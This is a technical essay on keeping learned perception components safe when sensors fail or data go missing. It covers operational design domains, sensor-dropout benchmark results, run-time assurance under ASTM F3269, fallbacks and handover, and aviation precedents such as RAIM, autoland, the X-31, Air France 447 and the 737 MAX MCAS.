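Overlap between the ODDs then becomes useful. If two height ranges overlap by 10 m, any uncertainty interval up to 10 m wide that lies within their combined range fits inside at least one of them. The paper's detector for 20 to 50 m and a third one for 40 to 60 m overlap by this amount. The system can use the first for an uncertainty interval of 38 to 46 m and the second for one of 43 to 52 m. But the ranges of the detectors for low and medium heights meet only at 20 m, so neither detector is valid throughout *K* in the earlier case of an aircraft flying at 4 m/s somewhere between 15 and 25 m.

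The aircraft could still run both detectors and continue its landing only if neither finds anyone. One of the two must be inside its ODD. The pair misses a person only when both detectors do, so its miss rate is no higher than that of the valid detector, whichever one that is. However, the detector outside its ODD adds false alarms. These are acceptable when they only make the aircraft break off a landing, but not for a car that would brake hard on a motorway. The approach also needs enough computing power for both detectors, and Torens and colleagues consider it typically infeasible to run all detectors at once, especially on a small drone.

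The replacement can also be a person. Brettin and colleagues describe an automated car that reaches a construction site outside its ODD and calls a remote driver. If the radio connection fails halfway through, the remote driver can't control the car, and the automated system can't be relied on to stop it safely because the car is still outside the ODD. They therefore propose allowing remote driving only where a dedicated on-board system can bring the car to a minimal risk condition. Any switch to another component raises the same issue, because it leaves one fewer alternative for the next failure.

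### Training a component to work without an input

A third possibility is to keep the same component and train it to cope when one of its inputs is missing. Much of the recent work concerns detectors for automated driving that combine cameras with lidar. *CrossRay3D* (2025) reports that one such detector, TransFusion, fails without lidar, and that another, SparseFusion, cannot function if either the cameras or the lidar are completely unavailable. The paper's own detector, also called CrossRay3D, is designed to depend less on any single sensor, and the paper reports that it has an accuracy of 70.6% when camera information is missing.

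That figure is a mean average precision (mAP), which combines precision and recall into one score, averaged over object types. Li, Ma and Li (2026), in *ModalPatch*, used the same measure to test four detectors on nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 driving scenes recorded in Boston and Singapore with six cameras and a lidar. They randomly and independently dropped the camera data and the lidar data in 10%, 30% or 50% of cases. They then repeated the tests with ModalPatch, an add-on that predicts the missing data from earlier moments. The table gives mAP in per cent.

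| Detector | Nothing dropped | 10% dropped | 30% dropped | 50% dropped | 50% dropped, with ModalPatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 59.7 | 48.9 | 35.5 | 46.3 |
| BEVFusion | 68.7 | 60.7 | 43.3 | 27.7 | 31.4 |
| CMT | 70.1 | 60.5 | 42.9 | 27.2 | 44.2 |
| MEFormer | 71.5 | 62.9 | 45.4 | 27.9 | 44.1 |

UniBEV is the least accurate detector with complete data and the most accurate when half the data are missing. A developer who chose a detector by its accuracy with complete data would therefore have picked one that performs worse when half are missing.

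These results concern brief interruptions, not permanent sensor failure. At a drop rate of 50%, both kinds of data are missing a quarter of the time and both are present another quarter, so the score mixes very different situations. ModalPatch also depends on recent real data. It keeps the last six frames, and when a sensor delivers nothing, it stores its own prediction in place of the missing frame. After six missing frames in a row, it holds only predictions for that sensor. Li and colleagues recognise that errors can build up this way, and make the detector give less weight to predictions it estimates to be unreliable. But even a good prediction cannot reveal a pedestrian who stepped into the road after the data stopped and whom no other sensor has detected.

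*MambaFusion* (2026) tests a detector after the complete loss of its cameras or its lidar. The detector was trained with sensor data randomly removed with a probability of 0.15. It kept 85.2% of its normal mAP without cameras and 67.3% without lidar. For a detector that normally scores 70%, those ratios would mean about 60% and 47%. The paper attributes the larger drop without lidar to lidar's greater importance for locating objects precisely in three dimensions.

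Radar can add a third source. In *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space*, Paek and Kong (2025) combine camera, lidar and a radar that also measures elevation, in a design meant to tolerate the failure of any of them. On the K-Radar dataset, they report an average precision of 87.2% for locating objects on a map-like view from above and 73.6% in three dimensions, improvements of 9.7% and 20.1% over existing methods. These overall figures are useful for comparing designs, but a safety case for driving without lidar needs results for the remaining sensors alone.

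Continuing in a reduced mode also requires a more specific measure than mean average precision (mAP). The MambaFusion paper says that its detector preserves "essential safety margins" after a sensor is lost, but the share of mAP it retains cannot establish that. mAP covers many types of object, so it could fall by a third because the detector places distant lorries badly or because it stops finding children at 30 m. The stopping-distance calculation requires the maximum distance at which the detector still finds nearly every pedestrian with the remaining sensors.

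How researchers simulate a failure also matters. *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (2025) uses a version of nuScenes in which a lost lidar delivers no points and lost cameras deliver all-zero images. It trains its detector on simulated losses of both kinds. A real camera may instead freeze on its last picture or send noise, and a detector that has learned to ignore an all-black image may still rely on a frozen one. The paper also tests on a dataset with 27 types of corrupted sensor data, which covers more of the ways a sensor can go wrong.

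### Why each configuration needs its own evidence

A component's accuracy without one of its inputs does not show that it is inside its ODD. Suppose a car uses lidar both to find pedestrians and to measure fog density, and its pedestrian detector has proved accurate with cameras alone in clear air. If the lidar fails, the detector can still run, but the car can no longer determine whether the air is clear, and therefore whether the detector is inside its ODD.

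Deleting sensor data from a recording also does not change the weather in which it was made. If heavy snow blocked the lidar, the component may be much less accurate than it was when tested without lidar data on an ordinary drive.

Engineers therefore have to treat each combination of working sensors as a configuration with its own ODD. *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (2023) describes computing systems in general this way, with each configuration covering part of the overall ODD. For the car without lidar, the narrower ODD might allow only daylight and clear air. The domain monitor has to check for fog another way, such as with a separate visibility sensor, and the test results for this configuration have to come from driving with cameras alone.

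The out-of-distribution monitor has to change as well. Dario and colleagues note that ODD monitoring in practice can check anything from operating conditions to the ranges and distributions of the network's input data. A monitor trained on normal data from a full set of sensors may reject every input once the lidar data are missing. If engineers switch off its lidar checks, they have to choose and test the remaining thresholds again.

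Evidence that a system can operate safely after any single sensor failure does not show that it can do so after several. A car may have one restricted domain where it can drive safely without lidar by relying on its cameras, and another where it can drive safely without cameras by relying on its lidar. Conditions that fall within both domains are still not safe for a car that has lost both sensors, because each domain depends on one of them still working.

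The number of configurations grows quickly. With *n* sensors that either work or don't, there are 2ⁿ. If each can also work poorly, there are 3ⁿ.

| Sensors | At most one lost | At most two lost | Any number lost | Each working, degraded or lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 27 |
| 7 | 8 | 29 | 128 | 2,187 |
| 12 | 13 | 79 | 4,096 | 531,441 |

The six cameras and one lidar on the nuScenes car have 29 possible configurations with at most two sensors lost. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate in one configuration is below one in a thousand, engineers need about 3,000 independent tests without a failure. Covering all 29 takes about 87,000 tests, before repeating them for different weather, roads and speeds.

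Designers can reduce the number by ignoring some sensors that still work. Suppose they test the car in only three modes: with all seven sensors, with lidar alone, and with all six cameras but no lidar. If one camera fails, the car stops using the other five and changes to the lidar-only mode. The 128 configurations then fall into four groups:

| What still works | Number of configurations | Response |
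|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1 | Full operation |
| Lidar, with at least one camera lost | 63 | Lidar-only mode |
| All cameras, with lidar lost | 1 | Camera-only mode |
| No lidar, with at least one camera lost | 63 | Fallback |

Three modes need about 9,000 tests by the same calculation. The car discards useful data, and using five working cameras might well have made it safer, but nobody would have shown that it did. Aviation already uses limited lists of permitted configurations, for instance when an airline dispatches an aircraft with inoperative equipment or an automatic landing system drops to a less capable mode.

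In *AviationLMM*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose a large model that would combine many kinds of aviation data. They consider discarding inputs or relying on spare hardware inadequate in complex situations, and want models that learn to cope with missing data and take account of how reliable each source is. Such a model would probably make better use of the remaining sensors. But its developers need evidence for every combination of sensors they allow it to operate with, or a proven reason why results for one combination also hold for another.

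## Switching the component off

If no tested configuration matches the sensors that still work, the system has to switch the learned component off. For safety purposes, a component is off when its output can no longer permit or steer anything that could harm people. Its processor may still be running. Switching off can take four forms:

| Form | What happens | Example on the air taxi |
|---|---|---|
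| Discarding the output | The component runs, but its result goes no further | The safety switch rejects the detections from one image |
| Withholding authority | The output still feeds displays, records or warnings, but cannot permit a dangerous action | A detected person can stop a landing, but an empty picture cannot permit one |
| Refusing to start | The system does not activate the component | The aircraft does not begin an automated approach without a height reading |
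| Handing over control | Another function or a person takes over the task | A pilot flies the approach |

Discarding an output can be dangerous if the rest of the system treats the missing output as a valid result. Suppose the detector sends the landing computer a list of the people it has found. If the safety switch only deletes the list's entries, the computer receives an empty list, just as it does when no one is on the vertiport. The switch has to send a separate message that no valid result exists.

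Leaving the component running without authority to act keeps its warnings available and lets engineers compare its output with other evidence before they rely on it again. Switching it off loses both benefits and adds a start-up delay when it is turned back on.

Keeping the component from starting is the easiest form of switch-off to make safe, because the system continues what it was already doing. This suits cases where a sensor was never fitted or failed before departure. Once the component is controlling something, switching it off requires a handover to another function or person that is ready to take over.

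### From Simplex to a standard

Run-time assurance prepares this handover in advance. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, members of the working group that revised the aviation standard on run-time assurance, trace the idea in *ASTM F3269* to the "simplex architecture" that Seto and colleagues proposed in 1998. A machine has two controllers, one that performs well but that nobody can fully verify, and another that performs less well but is simple enough to verify. The simple controller takes over when the other misbehaves. Sha, who applied the idea to aerospace in 2001, described it as using "simplicity to control complexity".

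The standards organisation ASTM International published the first edition of F3269 in 2017. The current edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is mainly for drones. It uses "complex function" for any function that has not gone through accepted aerospace design assurance, which includes most learned components. The architecture works as follows:

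1. An *input manager* checks the incoming data. It drops or marks invalid values, compares readings for consistency, and adds information such as their update rate and delay.
2. The complex function produces an output, such as a steering command.
3. A *safety monitor* compares this output, or the aircraft's behaviour, with a trigger threshold.
4. If the threshold is exceeded, the monitor selects a *recovery function*, which must keep the aircraft within fixed safety bounds.
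5. A *switch* passes on the output of the selected function, and only that one.

According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the input manager, monitor, switch and recovery function need the level of assurance that the complex function's task would require. Run-time assurance can still save work, because developers can change the learned component without repeating the whole certification. However, the standard warns against using it to make up for a poorly designed complex function.

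The trigger threshold has to lie inside the safety bounds because a recovery takes time. ASTM's 2017 edition divides that time into the delay in processing sensor data, the delay in reaching a decision, the delay before the recovery function starts to manoeuvre, and the manoeuvre itself. Suppose an air taxi may not descend below 20 m until something has confirmed that the vertiport is empty. If it sinks at speed *v* and can slow its descent at a rate *a*, the height it loses before it stops sinking is

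d = v(t_input + t_decision + t_recovery) + v²/(2a)

The aircraft loses about 4 m of height if it descends at 3 m/s, the delays are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 s, and it decelerates at 2 m/s². The monitor therefore has to trigger the recovery at 24 m.

### When the monitor receives no data

If the height reading stops, the monitor can't determine whether the aircraft has reached 24 m. F3269 has no requirement for which function the monitor must select in this case. Torens and colleagues observe more generally that designers decide where to place thresholds under the standard, and that researchers have written little about using run-time assurance to protect a complex function's inputs.

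The standard's definition of coverage provides part of an answer. Let *D_M* be the operating points at which at least one monitor can detect misbehaviour, and *D_RF* those at which at least one recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. The coverage is the set of points that belong to both:

D_RTA = D_M ∩ D_RF

Designers must ensure that the run-time assurance system operates only within this coverage. If the only monitor for a hazard needs the height reading, losing the reading removes that monitor's points from *D_M*. Under this interpretation, the standard rules out continued reliance on the complex function. But the standard excludes operation outside the coverage from its scope, so it gives no instructions for an aircraft already in the air when the reading is lost.

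Designers therefore have to write their own rule, which could have three parts:

- The monitor selects the complex function only if every reading it needs is valid, recent enough and within its threshold.
- Otherwise, the monitor selects a recovery function that does not need the missing reading.
- If the switch hears nothing from the monitor for a set time, it changes to a default recovery function.

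The third part covers a crash of the monitor. F3269 requires designers to detect and handle monitor failures, but it lets the switch accept selections only from the monitor. Without a default, the switch could keep following the last selection it received before the crash and leave the learned component in control.

The trigger height also depends on the permitted age of a height reading. If the monitor allows 0.5 s without a new reading, the aircraft may sink another 1.5 m before the recovery begins, so the trigger height rises from about 24 m to 25.6 m. Allowing 3 s would raise it to 33 m and leave much less of the detector's 20 to 50 m band usable. A shorter limit preserves more of the band, but then even brief interruptions in the readings will trigger a recovery.

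### Two systems for following a centreline

TaxiNet, the Boeing network that estimates a taxiing aircraft's distance from the runway centreline, has served as a test case for run-time assurance. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes a design in which three monitors make their own estimates of that distance:

| Monitor | How it estimates the distance | When the system uses it |
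|---|---|---|
| Satellite | Adds up measured velocity over time | By preference |
| Computer vision | Finds the painted line by conventional edge and pattern detection | If satellite data are unavailable or less accurate than vision |
| Inertial | Adds up measured acceleration, starting from the best earlier estimate | If both of the others are unavailable |

Losing one sensor therefore does not immediately force the aircraft to stop, but the inertial monitor can cover only a short outage. With the accelerometer error assumed earlier for the drone, the monitor's position estimate would be off by 2.5 m after 10 s, which equals the maximum deviation allowed in the TaxiNet simulations. Ten seconds may be enough time to brake, but not to taxi the length of a runway.

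The system can command normal speed, slow speed or a halt, based on both the aircraft's present deviation and where it would stop if it braked. Suppose an aircraft on the centreline points 10 degrees to one side and brakes at 2 m/s². From 10 m/s it stops after 25 m, 4.3 m off the line, while from 5 m/s it stops after 6.3 m, only 1.1 m off. Slowing down also gives the network time to improve its estimate and the monitors time to reach higher confidence, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops on the runway.

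The engineers tested the design with deliberately poorly trained networks. They trained one only on morning images and ran it at 4 pm, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. Cofer reports that the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe in both demonstrations. This shows that the architecture can contain the effects of a bad network, but a safety case would also need the rates of missed and unnecessary interventions. The demonstrations did not test what happens when the monitors lose their own data, because the defect was in the network.

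The engineers used formal specifications to generate the software that chooses between monitors and commands, along with a proof that the software is correct. The proof covers the logic of the choice, but it cannot show that the satellite monitor's estimate of its own error is right.

*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) applies statistical analysis and run-time monitoring to another camera-based network that guides an unmanned aircraft down a runway. According to Torens and colleagues, the monitor, R2U2, uses temporal logic to detect when conditions such as the time of day, a blurred image or dirt are degrading the network's performance. The system then switches to a different network or a conventional controller.

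Temporal logic lets engineers write conditions about when things happen as well as about their values. A rule can therefore catch missing data by requiring that "a valid position has arrived within the last 0.5 s", a condition that becomes false as soon as the data are too old. If the replacement for the component is a second network that uses the same camera, it may cope better with evening light but won't help when the camera fails.

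### What a fallback needs

Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) write in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that many studies of monitors for machine learning stop at raising an alarm. They consider responding to the alarm difficult because a simple backup controller often needs information about its surroundings that only a learned component can provide. Systems that rely on cameras usually respond by handing control to a person or braking hard. Either response can fail to meet the three conditions required of a fallback.

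The fallback must work without the lost sensor. The DLR drone could respond to a lost height reading by hovering, but many drones use satellite positioning to stay over one spot. If such a drone loses satellite signals, it can stay level and hold its height by barometer, but it will drift with the wind. In a 5 m/s wind it could drift up to 50 m in 10 s, possibly into a building. It can't return to its take-off point either, because that also requires satellite positioning. In the standard's terms, one lost sensor can shrink both *D_M* and *D_RF*.

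It must also be available from the current state. F3269 requires a recovery function's output to be ready at the moment the monitor selects it. When a sensor has failed, however, the system knows only the set *K* of states it might be in, and the fallback has to be safe from all of them:

F is sound only if F is safe from every s in K

If an air taxi's height could be anywhere from 15 to 60 m, a command to descend by 20 m could fly it into the ground. Climbing is safe from every height in that range if the air above is clear, so the aircraft can climb without knowing its height more precisely.

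Finally, the fallback must finish in time. Suppose the air taxi has enough battery power for five minutes of flight plus a landing, and the nearest alternative vertiport is 4 km away. At 15 m/s the flight there takes about 267 s, so the aircraft can hover for only about 33 s, waiting for its height reading to return, before it must leave to reach the other vertiport.

A car can usually meet these conditions more easily because it can stop. Braking in a straight line needs little information and takes a few seconds, and a stopped car needs no further control. The danger comes mainly from where it stops, and Ferreira and colleagues warn that emergency braking may be unsafe on a motorway. A taxiing aircraft can also stop, but it may then block a runway.

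An aircraft in flight has to keep controlling its attitude and height until it lands, so its fallback must work for minutes and include a safe landing. Some unmanned aircraft can instead terminate the flight deliberately. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German cargo-drone study, ALAADy, in which crossing a geofence triggers termination so that the aircraft cannot fly over a populated area. Termination may be acceptable for cargo above empty fields, but not for an air taxi with passengers.

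### Handing over to a person

A person can sometimes tell whether the component is within its operating domain when the system cannot. A pilot who can see the vertiport may be able to tell that it is empty without knowing the aircraft's exact height. Ground staff can tell the pilot over the radio that they have closed the site. A driver can see that the white patches on a road are snow, even if the car detects only that its sensor is blocked.

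Engineers also have to measure the pilot's limits. The 20 to 50 m band applies to the DLR detector, not to a pilot watching the video. But at 80 m a person on the ground covers few pixels for the pilot too, so tests of how reliably pilots spot people have to include such pictures and the workload of a real approach.

The display has to tell the pilot what has gone wrong. If a sensor fails and the pilot sees only "outside ODD", they may try to correct the height when the problem is that the height is unknown. Torens and colleagues suggest several levels of warning before the aircraft leaves its ODD, to give the pilot time to respond. This works for gradual changes, such as a slow climb towards 50 m, but a sensor can fail without any such warning.

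The greatest difficulty is the time a driver needs to take over. Ferreira and colleagues consider handing control to a driver hazardous when the situation demands a fast reaction. As mentioned earlier, a driver can need 35 s to stabilise the steering, and at 100 km/h a car travels almost 1 km in that time.

Designers have to plan for slow drivers as well as typical ones. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all drivers regain control within 5 s and that the times follow a log-normal distribution with a spread parameter of 0.5.

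| Time allowed | Share of drivers not yet in control |
|---|---|
| 5 s | 50% |
| 10 s | 8% |
| 20 s | 0.3% |

Allowing 10 s gives drivers well over the typical time to take over, but it is too short for about one driver in twelve. Allowing 20 s is much safer, provided something else can drive the car until then. If the lost sensor has left the learned component without a valid domain, the car needs another function to do this, such as one that slows down in its lane. Handing over to a person is therefore rarely a complete fallback for a moving car. An air taxi that can hover without the lost sensor gives its pilot more time.

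The person can also fail. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes an F-16 student pilot who passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under 10 seconds. At that rate it would have reached sea level in less than 9 more seconds, far too soon for anyone to wake the pilot and wait for a response.

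F3269 uses ground collision avoidance, which the US Air Force has installed on F-16s, as an example of run-time assurance with the roles reversed. The pilot is the unassured function, and an autopilot takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a design with two layers of backup, in which an automatic recovery function backs up a learned autopilot and the pilot backs up both. The recovery function can react immediately, and the pilot can handle situations that the recovery function was not designed for.

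### Turning the component back on

When the missing data return, the monitor may detect that the component is inside its ODD again. F3269 requires the monitor to support a return from the recovery function to the complex function. Under the standard, this return is a goal where possible but may sometimes be undesirable. The 2017 edition distinguished temporary recovery functions, which give control back, from terminal ones, which keep it until the flight ends, an arrangement engineers call *latching*.

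European guidance requires the system to "passivate" the component outside its ODD, and Torens and colleagues ask whether the system may later reactivate it. If not, a single brief exit from the ODD disables the component for the rest of the flight. They point out that developers would then have to make the component more reliable, provide a fallback that performs nearly as well, or narrow the component's range of uses.

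Latching protects against a sensor that has not really recovered. A loose connector can restore the signal for a few seconds at a time, and the readings may look normal until the next vibration. Latching is excessive, though, if a bridge blocks satellite reception for two seconds and the receiver then works perfectly. A system can distinguish many of these cases by allowing a return only under certain conditions:

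- Readings have arrived without a gap for a set time.
- They agree with an independent source, such as a barometer.
- Every ODD constraint is true by a margin.
- The sensor has not already failed several times on the same trip.

The system must also discard conclusions it reached before the gap. If the detector found the vertiport empty and then lost its height reading for 20 s, someone may have walked onto the site in the meantime, so the aircraft has to inspect it again before descending. For TaxiNet, Cofer uses an out-of-distribution monitor to help the aircraft resume after a temporary slowdown or halt.

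The margin prevents *chattering*, or rapid switching back and forth. A drone hovering near 20 m in gusty wind may cross that limit every second. If the detector loses authority below 22 m and regains it only above 25 m, small movements don't cause repeated switching. F3269 recommends preventing chattering and requires designers to avoid harmful jolts when control changes, since the two controllers may be giving quite different commands.

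False alarms cause unnecessary changes too. At the DLR detector's 15 images a second, an image monitor that wrongly rejects 1% of images would raise nine false alarms a minute. If the system reacts only to three rejected images in a row, and the errors are independent, the rate falls to about one false alarm in 18 hours, with a delay of 0.2 s. The real improvement would be smaller, because neighbouring images often contain the same shadow or reflection, so their errors are rarely independent.

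How long a false alarm keeps the component off depends on whether the system latches. Suppose false alarms occur at random at a rate of λ per hour. If the component returns automatically after *r* hours, it is available for a share 1/(1 + λr) of the time. If the system latches, the component stays off until the end of the flight, and it is available for an average share (1 − e^(−λL))/(λL) of a flight lasting *L* hours. The table uses a 30-second interruption and a one-hour flight.

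| False alarms per hour | Available with automatic return | Available with latching |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 95% |
| 1 | 99% | 63% |
| 10 | 92% | 10% |

Ferreira and colleagues list two criteria for a good monitor as keeping the system out of dangerous states and high availability. Automatic return keeps the component available for far more of the time, but at ten false alarms an hour, control switches about 18 times an hour. If one switch in a million caused an accident, switching alone would add 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ accidents per hour, more than the target of 10⁻⁵ used in the earlier example. Reducing false alarms to one every ten hours would cut this to about 2 × 10⁻⁷, and the component would be available at least 95% of the time under either rule.

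## How aviation handles missing sensor and integrity data

Pilots have long had to fly with failed or doubtful sensors, and regulators have written detailed rules for these cases. The most established rules specify, for each sensor, whether a crew may continue when nobody can confirm its reading. These rules concern conventional automation, which engineers program rather than train on data, so they don't cover what evidence a learned component needs.

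### When satellite navigation can't check itself

The closest precedent is satellite navigation, where a receiver can have an accurate position but no way to confirm it. Pilots need *integrity* as well as accuracy, meaning they can trust the position and will get a timely warning if they should stop using it. Many aircraft receivers provide this through receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), which looks for faults by comparing the satellite signals with one another.

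A receiver has to solve for four unknowns, its three coordinates and the error of its own clock, so it needs at least four satellites. Four measurements normally fit some position exactly, even if one of them is wrong. With more satellites, the receiver can fit a position to all the measured distances and examine the mismatch that remains. If *y* holds the *n* measurements, *H* describes the satellites' geometry and *x̂* is the best-fitting solution, the mismatch is

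r = y − Hx̂, SSE = rᵀr

If all the satellites are healthy and their errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, SSE/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with *n* − 4 degrees of freedom. The receiver raises an alarm when this ratio is higher than healthy satellites would plausibly produce.

| Usable satellites | Spare measurements | What the receiver can do |
|---|---|---|
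| 4 | 0 | Calculate a position, but not check it |
| 5 | 1 | Detect a fault, if the geometry is good |
| 6 or more | 2 or more | Often also identify the faulty satellite and exclude it |

A faulty satellite in some parts of the sky can shift the calculated position a long way while causing little mismatch between the measurements. The receiver therefore calculates a *protection level*, a radius around the calculated position that contains the aircraft with very high probability unless an alarm sounds. The check is available only if this radius is within the limit for the current phase of flight. The traditional limits are 2 nautical miles en route, 1 near an airport and 0.3 (about 556 m) on a basic satellite approach.

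If the protection level is 0.5 nautical miles, the receiver can support flight en route but not the approach, although its actual error may be only 5 m. An alarm means that the satellites disagree. When the check is unavailable, they may agree perfectly, but the receiver can't exclude a fault large enough to matter. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tells pilots in its *Aeronautical Information Manual* what to do in this second case:

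| Stage | Pilot's response when RAIM is unavailable |
|---|---|
| Planning | Use other navigation aids, choose another route or destination, or delay the flight |
| En route | Navigate by another approved means |
| Before the final approach | Do not begin the final descent, and follow the missed approach procedure |
| On the final approach | Break off the approach as soon as the warning appears |

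This is the strict rule from the safety-case argument, and it applies even though the position is probably right. The manual does allow a short validity time. Some older receivers may continue for up to five minutes on the final approach without showing a warning, so that the pilot can finish the approach. If satellite faults occur once in 10,000 hours, the chance of one in those five minutes is about 1 in 120,000. The allowance is defensible because engineers know roughly how often satellites fail and the receiver predicted before the approach that the check would be available.

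The method would not work unchanged on the DLR drone. A protection level of 556 m may be good enough for lining up with a runway, but it is too large to confirm that a drone is inside a geofence whose edge is 20 m away. Agreement between satellites also provides no evidence about fog or a dirty lens.

### Leaving the ground with broken equipment

The crew can still refuse to fly before departure, so aviation handles failures known by then with a list of equipment that may be inoperative. The manufacturer and regulator agree on a master minimum equipment list for each aircraft type, and an airline's own list may be stricter but not more lenient. Any equipment that affects airworthiness and isn't on the list must work.

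An entry in an aircraft's minimum equipment list gives the number of units installed, the number needed for departure, and any conditions. For example, an airliner can often leave with its weather radar broken if forecasts show no thunderstorms along the route. The airline then relies on forecasts instead of an on-board measurement, and restricts the flight to conditions in which forecasts are enough.

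Many entries also carry a repair deadline, commonly three, ten or 120 days, to limit how long the aircraft depends on the remaining equipment. Suppose an aircraft flies eight hours a day and has two sensors that each fail once in 10,000 flight hours. If one has failed, the chance of losing the other is about 0.24% over three days and 0.8% over ten.

A minimum equipment list could let the air taxi depart without a height source if the detector stays off and a pilot can inspect the destination and every alternate vertiport. The list would not help if the height reading stopped during the descent, because it governs only departure. Crews follow separate procedures for failures in flight.

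### Automatic landing in steps

As sensors or computers fail in flight, an automatic landing system drops to a lower level of capability instead of losing all of it at once, and it shows the crew the new status. A *fail-operational* system can complete the landing after a single failure. A *fail-passive* system disconnects after a failure without upsetting the aircraft, and the pilot must then land or climb away.

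Each capability has weather limits. The *decision height* is the height at which the pilot must break off the approach unless they have the required view of the runway or its lights. The figures below are typical minimums.

| Approach category | Decision height | Visibility along the runway |
|---|---|---|
| I | 200 ft | 550 m |
| II | 100 ft | 300 m |
| III | Below 100 ft, or none | Below 300 m, depending on the equipment |

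If an aircraft drops from category III to category I in 2 km visibility, the crew may hardly need to change their plan. In 200 m visibility, they have to divert. The failure is the same, but the weather is within the restricted domain only in the first case. Manufacturers test and certify each level in advance, so the crew never have to judge during the approach whether the remaining sensors are good enough.

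The response also depends on the time left. Fail-operational systems have an *alert height*, often 100 or 200 ft. If a failure removes fail-operational capability above that height, the crew normally breaks off the approach or uses higher limits. Below it, the system is designed to finish the landing after a single failure. An airliner descending at 700 ft per minute takes about nine seconds to cover the last 100 ft. If the remaining channel fails once in 10,000 hours, the chance of losing it in those nine seconds is about 1 in 4 million. Handing control to a pilot who can't see the runway would almost certainly be more dangerous.

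A learned component could use the same scheme if its developers had separate evidence for each level. An alert height would be harder to justify for the person detector, because the detector is outside its ODD below 20 m even when every sensor works.

### Altimeters that might be wrong

Automatic landings depend on radio altimeters, which measure height by bouncing radio waves between 4.2 and 4.4 GHz off the ground. In late 2021, US telephone companies were preparing to start 5G service between 3.7 and 3.98 GHz, and the FAA concluded that pilots could not rely on the altimeters if the new signals interfered with them. Interference might remove the height reading or make it wrong, perhaps without the aircraft or its crew detecting the error.

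In December 2021 the FAA issued airworthiness directives, which are legally binding safety orders. The directive for airliners and other transport aeroplanes prohibited automatic landings and several kinds of low-visibility approach wherever an FAA notice identified possible 5G interference. The FAA could do this because nobody had shown that altimeter readings were dependable there, and it did not have to show that any particular altimeter would give a false height.

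The FAA then narrowed the restrictions as evidence arrived. It compared the location and power of transmitters with the performance of particular altimeter models, and cleared combinations of aircraft and airports. In May 2023 it replaced the directive for transport aeroplanes with one that required airlines to have interference-tolerant altimeters from February 2024. Operators could fly the restricted approaches again once they supplied evidence or better equipment. Years of normal landings were not evidence that altimeters would work near the new transmitters, because none of those landings had taken place near them.

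### Airspeed on the X-31

These rules depend on somebody having identified the possible failure. On 19 January 1995, the experimental X-31 crashed near Edwards Air Force Base in California after its flight control computers kept using a false airspeed. The pilot ejected and survived.

The computers commanded smaller control-surface movements at higher airspeeds, because a surface has more effect when air flows past it faster. According to NASA's account of the accident, ice built up in an airspeed probe that had no working heater. The measured airspeed was too low, so the computers commanded larger movements than the aircraft needed. The aircraft began to oscillate and went out of control.

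A simple model shows how strong this effect can be. The force from a control surface grows with the square of airspeed *V*, so a controller that corrects for this divides its command by the square of the measured airspeed *V*ₘ. A false reading multiplies the aircraft's response by

(V / Vₘ)²

If the true speed is 200 knots and the probe gives 100, for example, the controller's response is four times as strong as it should be. Keeping a controller running after its sensor has failed can therefore be worse than flying with a less precise one. The X-31 had a backup mode with fixed settings that did not use airspeed, but nobody selected it in time. Ground staff had discussed the missing heater, but the warning did not reach the pilot before he lost control.

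A learned component that takes airspeed as an input could fail in the same way, and a domain monitor that used the same probe would miss any false airspeed reading within the permitted range.

### The handover on Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when its airspeed readings became inconsistent. The French investigation bureau, the BEA, concluded in its 2012 report that ice crystals had blocked the airspeed probes. The aircraft's systems detected the bad data. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls changed to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, in which the wings lose much of their lift.

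The computers had stopped relying on data they couldn't confirm, which by itself was a sound response. But the crew then had to fly by hand, at night and high altitude, without knowing why the automation had disconnected. They did not apply the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which is based on setting a known pitch and engine power. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed and stalled. Usable airspeed readings had returned within about a minute of being lost, but the aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

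The stall warning then made the situation harder to understand. The computers relied on angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When all the measured airspeeds fell below 60 knots, the computers treated these sensors' readings as invalid and stopped the warning, although the aircraft was still stalled. Lowering the nose was correct, but it could raise the measured speed enough to restart the warning. A domain monitor has the same flaw if it stops warning because its data are invalid, since the crew will take silence to mean that all is well.

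Having three airspeed probes gave the aircraft little protection, because all of them were flying through the same ice crystals.

### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

On the Boeing 737 MAX, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) automatically pushed the nose down when the angle of attack was too high. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any given flight, so it kept acting on a bad reading that a comparison with the other sensor could have exposed.

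On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, the angle-of-attack sensor feeding MCAS read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesian investigators found that MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the crew struggled to raise it. A false angle-of-attack reading also set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Boeing's revised software compares the readings from both sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees with the wing flaps retracted, it disables MCAS for the rest of the flight. Two readings aren't enough to identify the faulty sensor, but the software can disable MCAS anyway because pilots can fly the aircraft safely without it. The X-31, however, was aerodynamically unstable and could not fly without its flight control computers, so its designers had to provide another control mode.

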